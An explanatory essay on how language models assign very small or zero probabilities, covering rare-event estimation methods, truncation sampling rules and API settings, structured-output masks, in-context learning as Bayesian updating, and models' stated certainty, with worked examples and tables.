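Anyone with a model's logits can calculate the probability of a single token or string directly, even a probability as small as 10⁻³⁰. Sampling is necessary when an event covers too many strings to list, such as "the answer contains a false date", or when the input is random.

If an event never occurs in n independent samples, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand samples without the event therefore suggest a probability below 0.03%, but they cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰, because the event would almost certainly not occur in the samples at either probability.

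Importance sampling gets around this by making the event more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row, which is about one in a million. We can instead toss a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. It produces 20 heads in about 36% of trials, and we count each of those trials as

(0.5 / 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 0.0000027

instead of 1. The average over all trials then tends to the correct answer for the fair coin. A thousand trials give an error of about 4%, whereas a fair coin would need nearly 600 million trials for the same accuracy.

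Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often the model would rank a chosen token first. The model always gave its top-ranked token, so only the input was random. This probability can be exactly zero even under softmax, if no possible input puts the token first.

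They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution and picked tokens whose measured probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. Two kinds of method did better:

- Importance sampling used the model's gradients to favour inputs that raised the target token's logit, then corrected for having favoured them.
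- Activation extrapolation recorded the model's internal state on ordinary inputs and estimated how often more extreme states would occur. The better version split each state into two parts and recombined the parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it depends on finding inputs that produce the target token. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input for a given output. No search would find such an input, but treating the output as random would give a good estimate of the target's probability.

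Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and tokens in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which removed such zeros but can't be done when those probabilities are unknown. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate because it assumes that the two parts of a state are independent.

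Their alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states and scores each by how close the target token is to ranking first. It discards the states that score below a threshold, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the states pass each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹.

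Under a score that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily. Splitting samples from a simplified distribution fitted to the internal states, and some of its estimates were far too low where the fit was poor.

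For a chatbot, it is more natural to ask how often a fixed prompt leads to a certain kind of answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate this for harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model so that it gives such answers more often, sample from the altered version, and reweight each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, whereas the same number of plain samples would usually contain no harmful answers. Reweighting requires the altered model to give a positive probability to every answer the original could give. Softmax guarantees this, but cutting off the tail can break the guarantee.

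The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, so the comparison cannot confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴. Whether a probability that small matters depends on how often the model is used. A one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer is practically zero in one conversation, but as Angell and colleagues point out, a service that receives a million such queries a day should expect about one harmful answer a day.

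### Learned judgement or leftover smoothing

A small positive probability might reflect something the model learned about a particular continuation, or it might be an amount that almost any continuation would receive. The equal probabilities that add-one smoothing gave "cheese" and "moon" after "green" are entirely of the second kind.

Such a residue can have almost no effect on the training loss. For example, suppose a predictor uses an excellent model 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks one of 100,000 tokens at random. Its log loss is at most 0.0015 bits per token worse than the excellent model's. Yet it gives every token a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, including those that should have 10⁻¹⁵. A text of 1,000 tokens generated this way has a 63% chance of containing at least one token chosen at random. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) analyses a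 similar mixture for whole texts and finds that, in the worst case, even a small log loss may provide little control over long generated texts.

One way to tell whether a model's small probabilities reflect learning or are just residue is to compare continuations that are equally absent from the training text but not equally sensible. Residue would give them similar probabilities, whereas a model that has learned something relevant would give the more sensible ones higher probabilities. The language models in *Shades of Zero* passed a test of this sort, so their small probabilities were not just residue. The artificial-language study found evidence of both learning and residue, since its models learned to reproduce much of the language but still gave garbled sentences too much probability.

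A small probability is more informative when compared with others than on its own. If a model gives one ending a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a similar ending 10⁻¹², it has probably learned that people are less likely to write the second. The evidence on tail accuracy gives much less reason to believe that the second is a thousand times less likely.

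## Exact zeros from top-p, temperature and other sampling rules

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, but a deployed system may still be unable to write some tokens because its software can set their probabilities to exactly zero before it draws the next token. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the general method. The software chooses a set of allowed tokens, gives every other token a probability of zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.

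### The main rules on one example

The rules differ in which tokens they allow:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the highest one.
- A probability floor, or epsilon-sampling, keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed number ε.

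Temperature doesn't remove tokens. Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which makes small ones much smaller but never zero. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the most probable token every time instead (greedy decoding).

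The table applies each rule to five tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 70.6% | 29.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 63.2% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 60.6% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Floor, ε = 0.0009 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 82.9% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
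| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p at 0.9 keeps A, B and C because A and B add up to only 85%, and C brings the total to 95%. Min-p's cut-off is 0.05 × 60% = 3%, which removes only E.

Developers can also combine rules. If the software applies a temperature of 0.5 first, A and B together have 97.3% of the probability. Top-p at 0.9 then removes C as well, even though the model originally gave C 10%.

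The same top-p setting can remove a word with a probability of nearly 4% in one context and keep far less probable words in another. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only that word and removes sensible alternatives such as "was". After "The", it keeps over ten thousand words, so some must have probabilities below 0.01%.

A fixed floor has the opposite weakness. If 10,000 next words are equally plausible, each has a probability of 0.0001, and a floor of 0.0009 would remove them all. Hewitt and colleagues therefore proposed eta-sampling, which lowers the floor when the model spreads its probability widely:

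cut-off = the smaller of ε and √ε × e^(−h)

Here h is the entropy of the next-token distribution. If the distribution is uniform, e^(−h) is the probability of each token. With ε at 0.0009, the cut-off for the 10,000 equally plausible words falls to 0.03 × 0.0001 = 0.000003, so the rule keeps all of them. In the five-token example, the cut-off stays at 0.0009. Human judges found long documents generated with eta-sampling more plausible than those generated with earlier rules.

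### Why developers cut off the tail

Hewitt and colleagues start from the difference between scoring text and writing it. A model that scores text should give even bad text a positive probability, so that it can rank one bad text above another and avoid an infinite log loss. A model that writes should produce only good text. They treat a language model as a mixture:

model's distribution = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution

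The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform, and λ is close to 1. Suppose smoothing makes up 20% of the total probability and is spread almost evenly over 50,000 words. Each word then gets about 0.0004% from smoothing, and any word with a clearly higher probability must have a positive true probability. Truncation should remove the words whose probability comes entirely from smoothing. By this standard, removing a word with a probability of 4% is a mistake, because smoothing could account for only about a ten-thousandth of it.

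They showed the danger of smoothing with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. The model produced locally coherent text without smoothing, but with uniform smoothing it produced nonsense once it sampled a word that never appeared after the previous four in its training text. It then had no counts for the new sequence, so it could use only the smoothing distribution.

The near-uniform mixture is an idealisation. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* justifies cut-offs without assuming that the errors are evenly spread. Suppose a model never gives a token less than 99% of its true probability. The tokens that can really occur then receive at least 99% in total, which leaves at most 1% for all the others. Any token above 1% must therefore be a real possibility. In general, if the model never underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by more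 than δ, a safe cut-off is

1 − e^(−δ)

This guarantee is weak when the model makes larger errors. If the model sometimes gives a token half its true probability, the safe cut-off rises to 50%, far above any floor in normal use. The theorem therefore shows how a cut-off could work, but not that a floor of 0.0009 removes every bad token. Cut-offs also remove good tokens. If a model ranks a bad token above a good one, because of the limited size of its hidden state or any other fault, no cut-off can remove the bad token and keep the good one.

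One bad token can also derail the text that follows. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measures this effect in models with up to about 70 billion parameters by comparing the average entropy of a model's predictions as it generates text with its average log loss on human text. The two would be equal if the model's uncertainty matched its errors. Instead, entropy rose as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

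Larger models barely reduced this gap in ordinary prose. At the rate the paper found for recent model families, cutting the gap to a tenth would take a model roughly 50 million times as large. Better models therefore still benefited from about as much truncation as weaker ones. The gap shrank much faster for code, probably because code has fewer rare elements.

Lower temperatures reduced entropy but increased log loss on human text, meaning that the models assigned lower probability to what people write. Training models to follow instructions had the same two effects and left the largest models with too little entropy. Chat models may therefore need less truncation than their base models, because later training has already moved probability out of the tail.

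### How often people choose the tokens that samplers remove

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured which tokens in human writing truncation would exclude. They used 5,261 texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news reports, and five open models: GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B. At each position, a model computed next-token probabilities from the human text so far, and the researchers checked whether each rule would have kept the token the writer used next.

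| Rule | Tokens kept on average | Model's probability for the removed tokens | Human tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 86 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 211 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Floor, ε = 0.0003 | 91 | 4% | 4.2% |
| Eta-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 89 | 5% | 5.3% |

Another analysis of the same models gave slightly lower figures for top-p, 8.0% at 0.9 and 3.9% at 0.95. The two floor rules in the table kept about as many tokens as top-p at 0.9 but removed far fewer of the tokens people had chosen. They did better because a floor keeps more tokens when many are plausible, which is when writers' choices are hardest to predict.

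A writer's token was usually the model's first or second choice, but its average rank was between 50 and 155 because a few of the writers' tokens ranked very low. Truncation mostly removed content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate test of three GPT-2 models, top-k at 50 removed 24.4% of the tokens in content words but only 2.7% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

The last two columns of the table are nearly equal, so people chose tokens from the tail about as often as the models predicted. This is evidence against the idea that the tail is mostly smoothing error. If half of the tail's probability were error on top of the true amount, people would choose tail tokens only about half as often as predicted. But a model could give the tail the right total probability and still divide it badly, with too little for the few words that fit and too much for thousands that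 do not. Sampling from the tail would then often produce nonsense.

Garcés Arias and colleagues caution against using these figures to calculate the probability that a sampler could reproduce a whole passage, because exclusions may depend on one another. If top-p at 0.9 excluded each human token independently with probability 8%, only 0.02% of 100-token passages would contain no excluded tokens. But exclusions might cluster, for example in passages full of names or technical terms, and leave many other passages with none. In the extreme case, all the exclusions would fall in 8% of the passages, and a sampler could reproduce the other 92% word for word.

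The researchers also tested whether the exclusions make machine-written text easier to recognise. Their classifiers measured only how predictable a text was and how varied its wording was. Given one machine text and one human text, they ranked the machine text as more machine-like about 97% of the time, averaged over many models and settings. Replacing top-p with a low probability floor made text from Qwen2-7B considerably harder to detect. Results for GPT2-XL were mixed, and some floors made its text slightly easier to detect. Truncation probably contributes to the difference between human and machine writing but is unlikely to be the only cause.

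### Settings in current systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let developers choose these settings freely for their newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. Google ignores all three settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and plans to reject requests that include them in later generations.

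Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives exact limits in *Claude Fable 5* for an earlier Claude model released in June 2026. Temperature must be 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Top-p must be 0.99 or higher, and developers cannot use top-k. The strictest permitted setting therefore removes tokens with a total probability of at most 1% at each step. In the five-token example, it would remove only E.

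For older Claude models, AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default top-p of 0.999, with top-k turned off. This default removes nothing from the five-token example. But if a model gives one token a probability of 99.9% or more, even this lenient setting reduces the probability of every other token to zero.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends a temperature of 1 for Gemini 3, which reasons at length, because lower values may cause the model to repeat itself or do worse on difficult mathematics and reasoning.

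Anyone who runs an open model can choose the sampling rule. The developer usually recommends settings, which can be much stricter than the limits for Claude Fable 5. In 2025, Alibaba recommended a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 for the reasoning mode of its Qwen3 models. Applied in that order to the five-token example, these settings keep only A and B. Software can add further truncation. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that the defaults of the library they used for part of their work could make the total truncation stricter than the setting they varied would on its own.

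If a company hides its sampling settings, outsiders can do little to find out whether it truncates the distribution or samples from all of it. OpenAI also tells developers to remove the options that return token probabilities from requests to GPT-6 Astra, so developers can only collect samples, and they can't tell from samples whether a token's probability is zero or just very small.

### Output formats that forbid tokens

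Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed format. OpenAI offers Structured Outputs for this, and Anthropic offers JSON outputs, named after a common data format, and a strict mode for the instructions Claude sends to other software. When OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in 2024, it explained that before each draw, its software works out which tokens would keep the answer valid and masks the rest.

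A mask can remove even the most probable token, which top-k, top-p and min-p always keep. Suppose someone asks whether a witness was telling the truth, and the model gives "unclear" a probability of 92%, "yes" 5% and "no" 3%. If the format allows only "yes" and "no", the mask removes "unclear", and rescaling raises "yes" from 5% to 62.5% and "no" from 3% to 37.5%.

Masks can also change the probabilities a model writes in its answers. A format that accepts only whole percentages from 1 to 99 would stop a model from writing "0%" or "100%". The written probabilities would then satisfy Cromwell's rule, but only because the format excludes those two answers. A model that would otherwise have written "0%" might write "1%" every time, whatever evidence the prompt contained.

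### Whether a sampler's zero is a belief

A sampler's zero lasts for only one step, unlike a dogmatic zero, which persists through every Bayesian update. After each new token, the model computes new positive probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the sampler applies its rule to those. Suppose "cheese" has a probability of 1% after "The moon is made of", and top-p at 0.9 removes it. If the user first pastes in a children's story about a cheese moon, the model may give "cheese" a probability of 80%, and the same rule will keep it.

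Together, the model and sampler do give some texts a probability of exactly zero. They could never write a sentence that contains a token the sampling rule removes at that point. But a user can type that sentence, and the model will respond to it normally. Bayes' rule is undefined when the evidence has a probability of zero, but the model can still compute next-token probabilities after any text that fits within its limits. In this respect the model resembles the reasoners in Kenny Easwaran's defence of zero credences, who can learn something that had a prior probability of zero.

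The sampler's zeros therefore do not show that the model assigns zero probability to anything. They also do not change the model's weights, unless developers later train it on text sampled this way. The sampler removes only tokens, so a system that cannot write "cheese" at one point might still write "a dairy product" or mention cheese in the next sentence.

But truncation can also remove every wording of an idea at once. Suppose an objection could begin with any of 20 words, each with a probability of 0.5%, while the words that continue without an objection are each more probable and total 90%. The objection has a 10% chance of starting at this point, but top-p at 0.9 removes all 20 words and reduces that chance to zero. A probability floor of 0.0009 would keep all of them. A rule that uses only the probabilities of individual tokens doesn't account for the fact that these 20 unlikely words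 lead to the same fairly likely idea.

This matters most for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model samples its reasoning one token at a time, and each step can build on earlier ones. It can also do some work internally, but it cannot follow a long written argument if it never samples the first step.

Suppose token E in the five-token example begins the only approach that solves a problem, and the model gets one chance to choose it in each attempt. The table shows the probability that at least one attempt takes that approach.

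| Sampling | One attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 1% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten attempts, a temperature of 0.5 is almost as bad as top-p, because the chance of success is still only about 0.2%. With 10,000 attempts, sampling at that temperature will probably solve the problem, while top-p still can't. A low or zero probability at one step usually matters less in real problems, because a model may get several chances to start the right approach and can often phrase it in different ways. Truncation can also help by excluding bad steps that would spoil an otherwise good attempt.

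A person can supply the missing thought by adding a hint to the prompt. One way is to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which can force it past a token that the sampler would have removed. This is becoming less common. Anthropic rejects such requests for Claude Fable 5.2, and Google rejects them for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Developers can still put the idea in their own message if they have already thought of it.

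## Experiments on learning from evidence in the prompt

A language model can learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt lists a few words, each followed by its reverse spelling, the model may spell the next word backwards without being told to. In-context learning is the closest thing a language model has to updating on evidence, so researchers can use it to test whether evidence can lead a model to a hypothesis that its training made very improbable or left out.

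Nobody can list the hypotheses that a large model's training left out, but researchers can do so for a small network if they generate all its training tasks themselves.

### Networks trained on a limited set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w₁ to w₈. An example of the task consisted of eight random inputs and a target:

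y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The network received up to 16 examples of one task and predicted each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random, trained the network only on those, and tested it on new tasks.

They compared each network with two ideal predictors. One is a Bayesian who divides the prior equally among the training tasks and gives every other task a prior of zero. The other has a bell-shaped prior over all possible values of w, which leads to ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

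A smaller case shows how the first predictor fails. Suppose there is one input and only two training tasks, lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and the examples come from a line with a slope of 5. At the experiment's noise level, a single example (x = 1, y = 5) makes slope 3 about 26 billion times as probable as slope 1. The Bayesian predictor then assigns almost all its probability to slope 3, which is wrong, and more examples from the same line will only increase that probability.

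With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like this narrow Bayesian, doing well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Extra training on the same tasks made a network more like the narrow Bayesian when the number of tasks was just below a threshold, which lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, extra training made the network more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression did.

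This is surprising because the narrow Bayesian has the lowest possible training loss, so the networks learned new tasks only by failing to reach that minimum. Imperfect memorization of so many training tasks doesn't fully explain the result. Raventós and colleagues also tested a Bayesian whose prior was a blurred version of the training tasks, and the networks did better than it on new tasks even when the amount of blur was ideal.

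A smaller network, however, crossed the threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so the larger one needed more varied training tasks to generalize beyond them. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 inputs to 2¹⁶ for 32.

The more recent *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* treats in-context learning as Bayesian prediction with the training mixture as the prior. On average, such a predictor adapts to tasks from that mixture faster than any other predictor. This guarantee doesn't cover tasks outside the mixture, where the networks of Raventós and colleagues did better than the theory predicts.

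### New kinds of function

The new tasks in that experiment were still linear. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on a mixture of straight lines and waves. From a few examples, the model could identify which kind of function had produced them and predict further points well.

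The researchers then gave the network examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and fitted neither the examples nor any obvious rule. The network had learned to predict lines and waves separately, but not how to add them together.

A second test used waves that were possible in training but extremely rare. The average frequency was 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 had a total probability of less than one in ten million, so the billion training sequences contained at most about 100 such waves. The network handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on the extreme ones.

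A low prior cannot explain that breakdown by itself. The examples contained no noise, so an ideal Bayesian would have needed only a handful of them to find the right frequency, even if that frequency had a tiny prior. More likely, the network was trained on too few such waves to learn how to predict them.

The networks in both studies output a single number instead of softmax probabilities over tokens. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried sorting the numbers into bins and using the bins as tokens, but couldn't get the training loss to fall significantly. The results are therefore evidence about what transformers learn from a limited set of tasks, and only indirectly about language models.

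### How many examples a low prior costs

If a model does give a task a positive prior, how many examples must the prompt contain? Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this from Bayes' rule:

probability of the next example = [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)]

Here n is the number of examples so far. The task that produced them has the prior ρ₊ and gives each example a probability of P₊, while the alternatives have the prior ρ₋ and give each example P₋. The number K measures how much the model learns from one example, and the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when K is 1. The right task reaches even odds with its rivals when

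n = ln(ρ₋ / ρ₊) / [K × ln(P₊ / P₋)]

The number of examples thus grows with the logarithm of the prior, and halving K doubles that number. The table uses the formula with K = 1, P₊ = 80% and P₋ = 20%.

| Prior of the right task | No examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 75% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One in a million | 20% | 20% | 51% | 80% | 80% |
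| One in a trillion | 20% | 20% | 20% | 51% | 80% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With a tiny prior, the predictions hardly change at first, then improve over the course of a few examples. An experimenter who stops after ten examples cannot tell a prior of one in a trillion from a prior of zero.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers trained on artificial text from five equally common random processes. The priors they inferred from the networks' behaviour were roughly equal, matching the training data. They also fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. Its average error, relative to the mean of the curve, was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law. Two other formulas did worse.

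The results for real language models were less clear. On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, and the three alternatives had errors of 0.160 to 0.168. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. The tasks in the artificial test had priors of about one in five, so it doesn't confirm the formula for a prior of one in a million.

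A low prior can cause more errors if the model misjudges the evidence. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* makes this argument about tasks with only one right answer, such as decoding a message in which every letter has been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The prior of the right sentence wouldn't affect an exact Bayesian's answer, because no other sentence fits the coded message. But suppose the right sentence has a prior of 10⁻¹² and a more ordinary wrong one has 10⁻⁸. If the model correctly gives the coded message a probability of 1 under the right sentence, but mistakenly gives it 0.001 instead of zero under the wrong one, it will judge the wrong sentence 10 times as probable as the right one.

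### Testing for Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating implies the martingale property, which researchers can test without knowing a model's prior. Suppose a model sees 50 coin tosses, predicts the next one, and then continues the sequence with tosses it generates itself. These tosses contain no new information about the coin. If the model is Bayesian, its predicted probability of heads may therefore rise in some continuations and fall in others, but the average across continuations must equal the original prediction.

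In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses after 50 real ones, although GPT-4 often failed. More models drifted when they generated 100 tosses. Most also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

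These models are old, but the test would have limitations with newer ones too. The equal-logit model passes because its predictions never drift, even though it can't learn from any run of heads. A model that fails may still be able to learn, since the networks of Raventós and colleagues learned new tasks by departing from the Bayesian ideal for their training tasks. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review, mentions another departure, in which the order of the examples in a prompt affects language models' predictions even when it carries no information.

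He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same idea to written reasoning. If a model's first opinion predicts which way its opinion will move, the model is probably defending that opinion instead of examining it. They fitted a line to many such changes:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

A Bayesian has an M of zero on average. An M of 0.1 means that a model starting 10 percentage points more confident moves about 1 point further upward at each step of its reasoning.

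The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a debating forum, and on decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Instructions to think critically hardly reduced the overall average. In forecasting, higher values of M were associated with less accurate predictions.

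He and colleagues measured how models respond to their own reasoning rather than to new facts, and a model that never changed its estimates would get a perfect score of zero. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Ritwik Gupta and others in which models started with biased expectations about a coin but followed Bayes' rule after enough tosses. So a model can respond properly to a long run of simple evidence and still become more confident in its initial answer as it reasons about a complicated question.

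### Learning a traveller's preferences

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models evidence in the prompt and compared their use of it with an exact Bayesian calculation. A simulated traveller chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the model had to infer the traveller's preferences from these choices. There were 624 possible travellers. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

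| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian | 58% | 81% |

Tiny priors cannot explain this failure, because the Bayesian started with equal priors of 1/624, which fewer than ten bits of evidence can raise to even odds. Extending the conversations to 30 rounds also brought no meaningful improvement. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. A model that keeps this assumption acts as if travellers with other preferences had a prior of zero, even though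 it assigns a positive probability to every flight number it could recommend.

The last two Gemma rows show that the network did much better after further training. Training it to copy the Bayesian's guesses worked better than training it on the right answers, even though many of those guesses were wrong. The model can learn how to use evidence from guesses that reflect the evidence so far, whereas the right answer in round one depends on tastes that nobody could know yet. The skill carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products.

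Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of these Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The model trained on the Bayesian's guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The researchers could read approximate probabilities for the traveller's possible tastes from the first model's middle layers. When they copied this information into the model trained on correct answers, its recommendations became more Bayesian, but still less Bayesian than the first model's.

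This is some of the best evidence that a language model can hold something like a credence in a hypothesis, separate from its next-token probabilities. But researchers trained the model for the purpose, and the few hundred hypotheses were all in its training data.

### How often models state 0% or 100%

A model with softmax outputs can still write "0%", so the probabilities it writes need separate tests. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for probabilities about everyday scenes. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

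Jhang asked the models either for a single probability or for five possible probabilities with weights, and took the weighted average of the five. The second method reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in every set-up, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points, so at least 39% of the single answers in one set-up must have been at the ends. How often a model appears certain therefore depends partly on the question's format.

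Jhang also describes *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), in which people and eight reasoning models judged 210 everyday inferences. People's ratings covered the whole scale, while the models rarely used the middle. A larger reasoning budget made no significant difference.

People and language models are often wrong when they say they are 100% sure. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answering yes-or-no questions were right only 81% of the time when they claimed to be completely sure, and the models were about equally overconfident at that level. Being 100% sure of "yes" means giving "no" a probability of 0%, so about a fifth of these answers gave the correct option a probability of zero.

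Stated probabilities can also contradict one another. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' confidence in each of four answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 135% and 315%, depending on the method and on who had supposedly proposed the answer.

In forecasting, a model can also assign a zero by omission. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) asks models to list possible outcomes with probabilities and gives any outcome they leave out a probability of zero. To keep the log loss finite if that outcome happens, the benchmark treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sets the minimum at one in a million.

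Such limits make evaluation practical, but they can reward false certainty if developers also use them in training. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves this for the limit of 0.001. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.0005. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 0.0005 and one who said zero lose the same amount, because the limit applies to both. If it doesn't happen, the one who said zero does slightly better, so stating zero is the better policy.

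*AlphaBet* instead trains its model with the Brier score, which measures squared errors and needs no such limit. The model then minimizes its expected penalty by stating true probabilities, but stating zero for an event with true probability δ adds only 2δ² to that penalty, which is half a millionth in this example. A model could therefore learn to round small probabilities down to zero with almost no increase in its penalty.

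### Whether a model can revise a stated 0%

New evidence generally changes the probabilities that models state. Jhang gave each model one sentence that made a claim more likely and, separately, one that made it less likely. On average, the stated probability moved 16 to 29 points in the right direction. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, it moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence began with "Someone said that", as one would expect if the models trusted hearsay less. The average movement combines the two changes so that the starting probability cancels out, and therefore does not show what happened to claims that started at 0%.

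Forecasts about real events seem to move less readily. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave models 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a relevant news item, and compared the models' revisions with those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. They found that the models often revised their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Jhang also objects that the study's main measures don't directly compare how far the models and the humans revised their forecasts.

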